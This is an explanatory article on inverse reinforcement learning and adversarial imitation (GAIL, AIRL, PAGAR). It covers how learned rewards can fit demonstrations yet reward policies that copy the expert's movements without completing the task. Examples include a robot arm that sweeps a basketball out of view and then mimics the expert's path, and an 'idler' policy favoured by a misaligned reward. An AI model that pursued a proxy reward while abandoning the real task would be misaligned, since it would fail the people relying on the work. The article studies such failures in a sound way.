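# How inverse reinforcement learning fails: policies that match part of the expert's behaviour, and learned rewards that stall training

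## How a reward is learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recordings of an expert at work, usually to train a machine on that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. IRL exists because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to capture in a reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They could both drive, but neither felt able to specify how to weigh a safe following distance against a reasonable speed.

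The procedure can fail in two ways. First, the robot may copy much of the demonstrated behaviour but still fail at the task. For example, after training on recordings of people who fetch a key, unlock a door and walk through it, the robot may walk to the door and push without ever getting inside. Second, the learned reward may be the same everywhere the robot has reached so far. No small change in its behaviour then scores better than any other, so training stops improving.

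### A task with a key and a door

An agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 2, a key lies in cell 1, the goal is cell 5, and a locked door stands between cells 4 and 5. The *state* is everything the next step depends on, here the agent's cell and whether it holds the key. The three *actions* are move left, move right and pick up. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The expert's policy is to go left, pick up the key and then go right four times, which takes six actions and ends the episode.

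The true reward is 1 for the step through the door and 0 for every other step. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* gamma once for every step of delay. The expert goes through the door on its sixth action, after five steps of delay, so with gamma at 0.9 its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent that took two extra steps would get about 0.48.

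*Occupancy* is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. The expert spends a sixth of its decisions on each of six pairs. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a discounted count instead, in which a visit after t steps weighs gamma to the power t. The expert then has an occupancy of 1 on "left from cell 2 without the key", 0.9 on the pick-up, and so on down to 0.59 on the step through the door. The discounted count is useful because of an identity. For any policy π and any reward f,

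J(π, f) = Σ ρ(s, a) · f(s, a),

where J is the expected return, ρ is the policy's occupancy and the sum runs over all pairs of state s and action a. For the expert on the true reward, every term vanishes except 0.59 × 1. It follows that two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under *every* reward, including one that nobody has written down. A learner that copies the expert's occupancy exactly therefore does as well as the expert without ever finding out what the expert was after.

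### Many rewards fit one expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem in the form that later work inherited. Given an environment and an expert's optimal behaviour, either the whole policy or a finite set of recorded runs, find the reward function that the behaviour optimises. When the states are finite in number and the reward depends only on the state, the requirement is a set of linear inequalities, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write out. For every action a,

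(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_E holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities if the agent always takes action a. The inverse matrix converts rewards into the expert's long-run value in each state. The condition means that the agent can't do better by departing from the expert's choice once and then returning to the expert's policy.

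Setting R to zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The all-zero reward fits any demonstration of any task, but it is useless for training. Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

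Even after a reward of zero everywhere is ruled out, many rewards still fit the expert's behaviour. On the key task, one point for reaching the goal fits, and so does a penalty of one point for every step before it. The task has eight states before the goal (four cells, with or without the key) and three actions in each, so a full reward table has 24 entries. The expert's action probabilities give only 16 independent numbers, because they must add up to one in each state. Rawat and Rust (2026) generalise this count in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics. Even when the environment and the discount factor are known, an analyst must fix one reward per state in advance to determine the rest. They also give an extreme case, for an expert who acts with some randomness, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm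 of the probability that the expert takes it. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond the policy itself.

### Matching what the expert's behaviour adds up to

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the true reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known *features*, measurable properties of a state such as "in the middle lane" or "has just hit another car". A policy's *feature expectations* are the average discounted totals of each feature, and its return is the weighted sum of those totals. If a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one.

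Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates two steps. It first finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with those weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. It stops when the widest margin falls below ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds has an upper bound, which grows slightly faster than the number of features. They also noted that the final weights need not be the expert's.

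The guarantee assumes that the features can express the true reward, and the error grows with whatever part of the reward they miss. It is also useful only if ε is small compared with the expert's return. On the key task that return is 0.59, so a match to within 0.6 guarantees nothing about the door. If the only reward came at the end of fifty steps, the expert's return would be about 0.006, and a learner could be very close to the expert by this measure and never finish.

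*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that feature matching leaves a second ambiguity, because many policies, and many mixtures of them, produce the same feature totals. The paper resolves this with the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the distribution over paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. In an environment without chance, a path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its reward, so paths of equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

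Learning consists of adjusting the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is the expert's feature totals minus the totals expected under the current model. If the expert spends more time on motorways than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Maximising the probability of the recorded paths also deals with the all-zero reward, which makes every path equally likely and so poorly fits any expert who does not choose paths at random.

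Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. This was a moderate gain over the 72.4% achieved by a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The test measured how well the learned reward predicts drivers' routes, but did not show that its weights are the drivers' own. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) note that maximum entropy resolves the ambiguity about policies but not the one about rewards.

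### A game between a reward and a policy

All of these methods compare the expert with the learner, adjust the reward where they differ, and retrain. Written as a game between two players, the common form is

min over π, max over f: J(expert, f) − J(π, f).

One player picks a reward f from some permitted class to make the expert outscore the learner by as much as possible. The other player picks a policy π to close that gap. Ho and Ermon write the game with costs in place of rewards, which only flips the signs. By the identity for returns, the gap equals the sum over all state-action pairs of (expert's occupancy − learner's occupancy) × f, so the reward player does best by assigning high rewards to pairs the expert visits more often than the learner and low rewards to pairs the expert visits less often.

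The class of functions allowed for f determines which differences between the learner and the expert the reward player can detect. If f must be a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length at most one, the highest value the reward player can achieve is the distance between the two sets of feature expectations, and the game reduces to Abbeel and Ng's method. If f may be any function, Ho and Ermon prove that the final policy has exactly the expert's occupancy. With a finite set of recordings, however, an exact match would forbid the learner from entering any state that does not appear in them.

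Once the learner's occupancy matches the expert's, the gap is zero for every f, so the outcome of the game can't be used to choose between rewards. This is a problem when the goal is to learn the reward rather than the policy.

### One round of GAIL

In Ho and Ermon's own algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the reward player is a *discriminator*, a neural network that classifies pairs of state and action as the expert's or the learner's. Its output, D, is here the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that it came from the learner.) Suppose the expert picks up the key in all ten demonstrations of the key task. A round begins with ten fresh runs of the current policy, and the learner picks up the key in two of them.

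The discriminator's update then raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's. A discriminator that fitted these counts perfectly would give the pick-up a D of 10/12, or about 0.83. It would give a D of 0 to pushing against the locked door without the key, which only the learner does.

The policy then takes a step of reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D) as its reward. The pick-up gets a reward of 1.79 and the push gets 0, so the policy shifts towards picking up the key. Estimates from a handful of runs are noisy, so Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one step. Then the next round starts.

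If the learner now picks up the key in eight runs out of ten, D for the pick-up falls to 0.56 and the reward for it falls to 0.81. At a perfect match, D is 0.5 for everything the expert does, and the reward for each of those actions is 0.69. The reward for picking up the key has fallen because the learner got better at picking it up, and at a perfect match it is no larger than the reward for any other step on the route.

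GAIL worked well as a way to obtain policies. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. On the harder physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. It matched the expert at moving a simulated humanoid, while behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state, never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better than GAIL on one task, controlling a reaching arm. Although GAIL needed few demonstrations, it needed about as many interactions with the environment as training on the true reward did.

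### What AIRL changes

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would outlast the game. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the discriminator has a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

The discriminator D takes the policy's own probability of the action, π(a|s), as a known number and learns only f. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, D is again 0.5, but this now means that exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f still reflects which actions the expert prefers. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s), the learned function plus a bonus for actions the policy seldom takes.

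By itself, this f is close to Rawat and Rust's extreme case, a reward that only encodes the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g, the reward itself, and a second term that depends on the difference between a function h at the next state and at the current one. The second term is a form of *reward shaping*, which changes how easy a reward is to learn from without changing which policies are best. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the state, a g that also depends only on the state recovers the true reward up to a constant. In their experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL at plain imitation and far better when the environment changed after the reward had been learned.

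GAIL and AIRL use different formulas to turn D into a reward, and a third formula, log D, is also common. All three increase with D, so each gives a higher reward to behaviour that looks more like the expert's.

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), as in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

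The first is never negative and the second is never positive, which affects whether an agent gains by prolonging an episode or by ending it.

### Keeping the policy or keeping the reward

Adversarial imitation learning produces both a policy and a reward, which comes from the discriminator. Someone who only wants a robot that does the task can keep the policy and discard the discriminator. The reward then only has to help the current policy improve at each point in training. A reward kept for reuse must guide policies that weren't part of the original training, perhaps in another environment or on another robot. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) mentions transfer between different robots as a possible benefit. GAIL's final discriminator is a clear example of a reward that is adequate for the first purpose but worthless for the second.

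In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps fitted a reward function for route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips. Using this learned reward to recommend routes improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process with no given reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Sun and van der Schaar count reinforcement learning from human feedback as IRL because it infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers, freezes that reward and uses it to train the model. This stretches the term, since the data are comparisons rather than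 demonstrations, but the learned reward is kept in the same sense.

Work from 2026 comes closer to the original problem. *rePIRL* (2026) uses IRL to learn rewards for the separate steps of a model's reasoning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge against the model, much as GAIL does. Its only demonstrations are reference answers, and the judge's probability is the reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fit a small discriminator that uses a few readable features to separate expert demonstrations from the model's own samples. They use the resulting reward to re-rank the answers of an unchanged model, and also to train a policy, with the reward changing as the policy does. They report improvements from both.

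## When a reward fits the demonstrations but not the task

A policy with exactly the expert's occupancy earns the expert's return, so a policy with nearly the same occupancy should earn nearly as much. This argument assumes that the true reward is among the functions the discriminator can express, that the learner matches the expert closely as measured by those functions, and that there are enough demonstrations to represent the expert's behaviour accurately.

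### The matching guarantee

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, proved a version of the argument for tasks of T steps with a reward between −1 and 1 at each step. Their discriminator chooses among functions half that size, between −½ and ½. Let ε be the largest difference it can find between the expert's average score per step and the learner's. Then

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 2Tε.

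The true reward is in the class, so the gap under it can't exceed the largest gap under any function in the class. That largest gap is 2εT, which is ε per step, doubled to undo the scaling and summed over T steps.

The worst-case gap for matching grows in proportion to the task length T, which is an improvement on behavioural cloning. A cloned policy that makes one mistake can end up in a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make more. Swamy and colleagues show that the worst-case gap for cloning grows with T², so making a task ten times as long multiplies the gap by 100 for cloning and by 10 for matching.

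Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, put all three premises into one formula for GAIL with discounted returns:

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ ‖r‖ / (1 − γ) × (policy error + sampling error + training error).

The *effective horizon* 1/(1 − γ) replaces T, and is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The factor ‖r‖ measures how hard it is to build the true reward as a weighted sum of the discriminator's functions, and equals the smallest total weight needed to do so. The policy error is the mismatch that remains even for the best available policy. The sampling error comes from the limited number of recordings, and the training error is how far the learner stopped short of the best match.

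If no weighted sum gives the true reward, the theorem doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a discriminator that can only output constants. With such a discriminator, the measured distance between the expert and any learner is zero, however badly the learner does.

In theory, the third premise takes a lot of data to satisfy. Part of the sampling error is 12Δ√(ln(2/p)/m), where Δ is the discriminator's largest output, m is the number of recorded steps and p is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With Δ at 1 and p at 5%, this term drops below 0.01 only after about 5.3 million recorded steps, and with an effective horizon of 100, even an error of 0.01 allows a gap of 1. In practice, learners need far less data. Xu and colleagues gave theirs three demonstrations on each of three simulated movement tasks, and GAIL still held up better than cloning as the horizon grew.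 The formula explains why GAIL copes with long tasks, but it can't guarantee how well a policy trained on a few dozen demonstrations will perform.

Recent theory has tried to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Let g be the acceptable gap in return. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reviews earlier results in which this number grows with 1/g for finitely many states and a deterministic expert, but with 1/g² in several more general settings. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches 1/g for stochastic experts too, by penalising large rewards and policies that stray from a reference policy. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. However, the faster rate applies to a gap that includes the two penalties, not to the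 difference in return alone. The guarantee also still depends on the premise that the task's reward belongs to the class of rewards over which the gap is measured.

### Ninety-nine steps out of a hundred

Suppose a robot has to carry a plug to a socket and push it in. The task takes 100 steps, and each step gives a distinct *frame*, or state-action pair. The true reward is 1 for the last step, the push, and 0 for the rest. The learner copies the first 99 steps exactly and then holds still, so its undiscounted return is 0, while the expert's is 1. This is an extreme case of *partial matching*, in which a policy reproduces part of the expert's behaviour but fails the task.

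The two occupancies differ in only 1% of frames. A classifier that judges one frame at a time can do no better than guess on the 99% they share, and is always right on the other 1%. Given equal numbers of frames from each, its accuracy is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%.

Swamy and colleagues' bound is too loose to help here. The best discriminator assigns ½ to the push and −½ to holding still, which makes a difference of 1 over the whole run, or 0.01 per step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows a gap of 2, which is twice the expert's return.

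To guarantee a gap below 0.1, ε would have to be below 0.0005. A learner that pushes the plug in on 95% of its runs has an ε of exactly 0.0005, and the best single-frame classifier is right 50.025% of the time. Classifier accuracy differs by less than half a percentage point between this policy and one that always fails. Anyone who judged the training by the discriminator's accuracy would think that both policies had nearly converged.

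A sharper proof would not help much, because gaps of this order do occur. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which the expert never steps off a cliff, but the learner steps off at the start with probability ε and then loses a point at every step for the rest of the run. Its average loss is about ε × T. The learner in the cliff example fails completely on a few runs, whereas the one in the plug example fails at a single step on every run.

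How useful the bound is depends on how the true reward is spread over the run. If each of the 100 steps earned 0.01, leaving one out would reduce the return by 1%. Simulated walking is close to this case because the walker earns reward at every step for moving forward. Much of the experimental support for adversarial imitation comes from such tasks. Leaving out one step can reduce the return much more in the plug task, and in tasks whose later steps count only if the earlier ones succeeded.

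### When the missing step earns too little

One reply is that a discriminator can score some frames much higher than others. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), has no upper limit. Because the learner never makes the push, a perfect discriminator would assign a probability of 1 to any push having come from the expert, and the reward for pushing would be infinite. A learner that maximised this reward would push the plug in even if doing so lost it reward on every other step, so the 99-step policy is not an equilibrium of the ideal game.

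This reply is right about the ideal game. Even a small reward for the push is enough if the learner loses nothing by pushing. The size of the reward matters when the learner must give up other reward to finish. Suppose the learner arrives slightly out of line with the socket and needs three corrective steps that appear in no demonstration.

The formula for the best reward in Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, shows what happens then. They add a penalty on the square of the reward, with weight c, averaged over the expert's and the learner's frames. The reward that does best under this penalty is

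r = (1/c) × (d_E − d_π) / (d_E + d_π),

where d_E and d_π are the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend on a frame. A frame that they visit equally often earns 0. A frame that only the expert visits earns 1/c, and one that only the learner visits earns −1/c. Holding still at the end costs the learner one step at −1/c. Lining up and pushing costs three steps at −1/c and earns 1/c for the push, a total of −2/c. The learner does better by leaving the plug out. Without the cap, a large enough reward for the push would have reversed this.

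Designers cap the reward because, as Al-Hafez and colleagues point out, if the measure of mismatch has no upper limit, the best reward has no upper limit either, which makes training unstable. For their 2026 guarantee, Zhou, Li and colleagues likewise assume rewards between −1 and 1 and add a quadratic penalty.

It is less clear how often such limits are needed in practice. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks while varying about 50 design choices. Clipping large rewards helped one exponential reward formula a lot, GAIL's formula slightly, and the others not at all. Regularising the discriminator (discouraging it from fitting the data too closely) made little difference on the easier tasks but mattered on a simulated humanoid and on harder tasks. A designer could therefore leave out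 clipping in many cases, but leaving out regularisation is riskier. The harder tasks that need it may also be the ones where a single step decides the outcome.

Limited capacity can hide the missing step even when nobody caps the reward. A common regulariser, the gradient penalty, pushes the reward function towards changing no faster than its input. Suppose the push and holding still differ by only 0.05 in the robot's measurements. A function that obeys the limit can then differ by at most 0.05 between them, while the true reward differs by 1. Building the true reward from such functions takes a total weight of at least 20, so Xu and colleagues' bound becomes at least 20 times as wide as it would be if the class contained the true reward. In their experiments, a moderate gradient penalty worked better than none, which lets the discriminator overfit the demonstrations, or a heavy one, which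 makes it miss differences that matter. If the measurements don't show whether the plug is in, no reward based on them can tell success from failure.

### Rewards that agree with the task

Judging whether a reward fits a task requires a definition of the task that doesn't depend on a reward. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) defines a task as an order over policies, which may leave some pairs unranked, together with a set of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every unacceptable one. (These are not the Zhou and Li of the 2026 guarantee.)

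A *task-aligned reward* is one under which every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Any other reward is misaligned. This test is stricter than requiring only that the best policy under the reward does the task. Zhou and Li note that even the expert's own reward can fail it.

The key-and-door task from the previous section gives an example. Suppose a run ends at the goal or after eight actions, a policy may depend on the number of actions taken so far, and a policy is acceptable if it gets through the door. The *door reward* is the true reward and gives 1 point for the step through the door. The *resemblance reward* gives 1 point for any action the expert takes in the current state and −1 for any other. Gamma is still 0.9.

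| Policy | Through the door? | Return, door reward | Return, resemblance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: fetches the key and goes through in six actions | Yes | 0.59 | 4.69 |
| Wanderer: steps right and back, then copies the expert | Yes | 0.48 | 1.90 |
| Idler: carries the key to the door, then repeats "pick up" until time runs out | No | 0 | 2.49 |
| Pusher: goes straight to the door without the key and pushes | No | 0 | −5.70 |

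Both rewards fit the demonstrations, because no policy scores higher than the expert under either. The door reward is aligned, but the resemblance reward is misaligned because it ranks the idler above the wanderer. The idler repeats five of the expert's six actions before it does anything wrong, while the wanderer begins with two actions that the expert never takes.

The best policy under either reward goes through the door. But training usually stops short of the best policy, and then the choice of reward matters. Under the resemblance reward, an agent that changes from wanderer to idler earns more reward, even though it stops completing the task.

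### Ambiguity that more demonstrations can't remove

If the expert is deterministic, a million recordings would all contain the same six actions, and both rewards in the table would still fit them. The problem is therefore separate from the sampling error in the matching guarantee. Zhou and Li cite Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Skalse and colleagues (2022) as showing that this ambiguity remains even with infinite data.

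Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Reward shaping, as used in AIRL, adds γh(next state) − h(current state) to the reward. If h is zero wherever a run ends, the added terms cancel over the run except for −h(starting state). This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so an aligned reward stays aligned.

The harmful cases are rewards that all make the expert's behaviour optimal but rank other behaviour differently. Demonstrations from a fixed expert show which action is best in each state the expert visits, but not how much worse the other actions are, or anything about states the expert never enters. For example, the six recorded actions don't show whether wasting two steps is worse than never opening the door.

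An expert who acts with some randomness reveals more about its reward, since it makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little. Suppose that the expert follows the maximum entropy model exactly, and that the analyst knows its action probabilities in every state, the environment and gamma. Rawat and Rust count only one number per state that is then left undetermined. These numbers are the h above, which is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. The damage from ambiguity therefore depends heavily on whether the assumed model of the expert is right, and even unlimited data from one expert in one environment may not settle that.

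Zhou and Li also argue that having few demonstrations is likely to cause a large loss under the expert's reward. They prove an upper limit on that loss, similar to one for demonstrations from an environment that works differently from the learner's. This limit allows for a large loss but doesn't show that one will occur.

### PAGAR: training on many rewards at once

Zhou and Li's remedy, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), trains a policy to do well under every reward that fits the demonstrations reasonably well, rather than under just one.

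1. **Build a set of candidate rewards.** In the simplest version, each reward r gets a score equal to the expert's return under r minus the best return that any policy can get under r. The score is zero if the expert is optimal and negative if it is not. The set contains every reward whose score is at least δ, a threshold that the designer picks. With δ at −0.5, for example, the set contains every reward under which no policy beats the expert by more than 0.5. The highest possible δ leaves only the reward that ordinary IRL would choose, and a lower δ lets in more.
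2. **Train two policies.** The *protagonist* is the policy that the designer will keep. The *antagonist* trains on the current reward alone, and shows how high a return that reward allows.
3. **Search for the most damaging reward.** The protagonist's *regret* under a reward is the antagonist's return minus its own. The search looks through the candidate set for the reward with the highest regret.
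4. **Retrain the protagonist to lower that regret, and repeat.**

The target is the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

min over protagonists, max over candidate rewards: (best return under r − protagonist's return under r).

The four policies in the table show why this can help. Suppose the candidate set contains the two rewards from the table, with the resemblance reward scaled down so that the expert earns 0.59 under both. The wanderer's regret is 0.11 under the door reward and 0.35 under the resemblance reward. The idler's regret is 0.59 under the door reward and 0.28 under the resemblance reward. The wanderer's worst-case regret is lower, 0.35 against 0.59, so PAGAR favours the wanderer, which gets through the door, even though the designer does not know which reward is aligned and PAGAR is not given that information.

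The rewards also need comparable scales. Without the scaling, the regrets under the resemblance reward are 2.79 for the wanderer and 2.19 for the idler. These are larger than any regret under the door reward, so PAGAR would prefer the idler. The expert's policy has no regret under either reward at any scale, so the scaling matters only for learners that do worse than the expert.

In practice the method runs on top of an existing IRL algorithm such as GAIL and uses that algorithm's loss in place of the score. Each round collects runs from both policies, updates the antagonist, updates the protagonist on both sets of runs, and then adjusts the reward to increase the regret. A penalty keeps the reward near the candidate set. Zhou and Li found that subtracting the two estimated returns directly gave noisy results, so their program uses bounds on the difference instead.

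### Experiments with PAGAR

The most relevant tests are two small maze tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. In DoorKey the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a target, and in SimpleCrossing it must find its way past obstacles. The program rearranges the objects for every run, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. It earns nothing unless it reaches the target, so a policy can't score well just by looking like the expert. In their slides for the paper, Zhou and Li add that the human expert sees the whole environment when giving demonstrations. A learner that sees less may be unable to match such an expert even in principle, which puts the second premise of the matching guarantee in doubt.

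With ten demonstrations, PAGAR reached high returns on both tasks in fewer practice steps than GAIL and VAIL, a variant of GAIL that limits how much information reaches the discriminator. When Zhou and Li cut the number of demonstrations to one, VAIL again learned faster with PAGAR than without it. On DoorKey, they also changed the form of the discriminator's output, and with either form PAGAR needed fewer samples than GAIL.

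They also gave the learners ten demonstrations from a version of SimpleCrossing with one obstacle line, but trained them in versions with more obstacles and in a different maze with four rooms. PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and a third method, IQ-Learn. This is good evidence that PAGAR can recover a goal that carries over to new layouts, although the policies were trained in those layouts.

On simulated walking and running tasks, where success is a matter of degree, PAGAR's main benefit was faster training. It reached about the same returns as the methods it was built on, and on the HalfCheetah task it took half as many iterations as GAIL and VAIL. IQ-Learn did poorly on one walking task but beat every other method, including PAGAR, by a wide margin on the others.

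Zhou and Li also combined PAGAR with RECOIL, a method that learns only from stored data. They averaged the results over four training runs.

| Task | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

Three averages went up and one stayed the same. The largest gain, on HalfCheetah, is smaller than the spread of RECOIL's results there, and four runs are too few to conclude much about it. RECOIL was already scoring well on these tasks, so the table is weak evidence about whether PAGAR prevents task failure. The maze results are much more direct evidence. All of this evidence comes from PAGAR's inventors.

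### What the remedy assumes

Zhou and Li prove that PAGAR finds an acceptable policy if three conditions hold. First, the candidate set must contain at least one task-aligned reward. Second, under the aligned rewards, the differences in return among the best policies must be small compared with their lead over the worst acceptable policy. Third, some policy must have low regret under every candidate, including the misaligned ones. Zhou and Li expect these conditions to hold more easily when the task has a yes-or-no outcome, as in the mazes, and consider it reasonable to assume that the expert's policy meets the third.

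Checking whether the set contains an aligned reward is hard because it requires knowing the task. The condition may also be stricter than necessary. *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which the agent chooses once between two routes. One route always leads to place B. The other always leads to place A, then continues to B with probability 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125, or about 25%. The task is to visit each place in at least half of all runs, so an acceptable policy takes the route through A between 50% and about 66% of the time.

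Each possible reward is a weighted sum of two terms: one point for being at A and one point for being at B. Given the example's demonstrations, maximum entropy IRL puts all the weight on A. The best policy under that reward always takes the route through A, so it reaches B in only a quarter of runs and fails the task. With a large enough set of candidate rewards, PAGAR's policy mixes the two routes in acceptable proportions and succeeds.

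No reward in this example is aligned, however. Under any weighting, the return rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as the policy takes the route through A more often, so it never peaks in the middle, where the acceptable policies are. PAGAR succeeded by compromising between rewards that would each have failed alone. This is encouraging for the method, but Zhou and Li's theorem doesn't cover this result, because it requires an aligned reward in the set.

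A more practical problem is choosing the threshold δ, which determines the size of the set. If δ is too strict, the set shrinks to the single reward that ordinary IRL would have used. In the two-route example, the highest possible δ was about 2.8, but PAGAR was sure to succeed only when δ was below 1.1. If δ is too loose, the set includes conflicting rewards, and no policy does well under all of them. In the mazes, Zhou and Li set δ by hand, at 0.8 for the version built on VAIL and 1.2 for the one built on GAIL.

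On the walking and running tasks with new practice, Zhou and Li left δ at its strictest value in every case but one. In theory, the candidate set then contains only IRL's own best reward, and they prove that PAGAR and ordinary IRL have the same solution in that case under ideal conditions. The faster learning on those tasks may therefore come from something other than the variety of rewards, such as the extra data from the antagonist. The reported comparisons don't show which explanation is right.

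Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the learner does. This requires someone to check whether the trained policy completes the task, because the demonstrations alone don't show that. Watching a few runs is usually much easier than writing a reward function, so the check adds little work for a designer who can recognise success. The advice is less useful for tasks where failure is hard to spot or where letting a bad policy run is too risky.

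## Matching the expert's movements without doing the steps

The robot in the plug example left out the last step of its task. A robot can also leave out an early step and copy everything after it. The later movements then look right on video but no longer achieve anything.

### The basketball task

*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm has to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. The learner has videos of an expert doing this, but no record of the expert's actions and no signal of success. It ends up sweeping the ball out of the camera's view and then moving its empty gripper to the basket along the expert's path.

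When Liu and colleagues trained the same method on only the early part of the demonstrations, the robot quickly learned to reach for the ball and grasp it. It failed to learn this when the reward also covered the rest of the video.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call *progress dependency*: the later steps of a task are useful only if the earlier ones succeeded. Moving the gripper to the basket helps only if the gripper is holding a ball, just as walking to the locked door helps only if the agent has the key. They saw similar behaviour in many other manipulation tasks.

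### A reward from comparing two videos

The reward in this experiment comes from *optimal transport* (OT), a way of measuring how far apart two collections are. Here the collections are the frames of the learner's video and the frames of the expert's. A frame now means a single image, although Liu and colleagues stack three consecutive images so that movement is visible. A cost c(i, j) measures how different the learner's frame i looks from the expert's frame j. Liu and colleagues compute it using features from an image-recognition network that they leave unchanged during training.

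Suppose both videos have T frames. Each learner frame has a weight of 1/T to distribute among the expert's frames, and each expert frame must receive a weight of exactly 1/T. Let μ(i, j) be the weight that goes from learner frame i to expert frame j. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest total cost, and the reward for the learner's frame i is

r(i) = −Σ c(i, j) · μ(i, j),

where the sum runs over the expert's frames. The reward is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise. If there are several demonstrations, the program uses the one closest to the learner's run.

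An image of the empty gripper above the basket is close to the expert's image of the gripper holding the ball there. The sweeping policy therefore loses reward at the start, when it fails to grasp the ball, but loses little for the rest of the run.

### Why the learner stays stuck

During training, the robot sometimes lifts the ball but usually drops it soon afterwards or fails to carry it to the basket, so the rest of the run looks unlike the expert's. Such an attempt earns more reward than sweeping does early on, and much less later.

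The following ten-step example, with invented rewards, shows the effect. A sweep earns −0.5 on each of the first three steps and −0.1 on each of the other seven. A failed grasp earns −0.1 on each of the first three steps and −0.6 on each of the other seven. A complete success earns −0.1 on every step.

| Attempt | Return, gamma = 1 | Return, gamma = 0.9 | Return, gamma = 0.585 |
|---|---|---|---|
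| Sweep | −2.2 | −1.74 | −1.01 |
| Failed grasp | −4.5 | −2.55 | −0.47 |
| Complete success | −1.0 | −0.65 | −0.24 |

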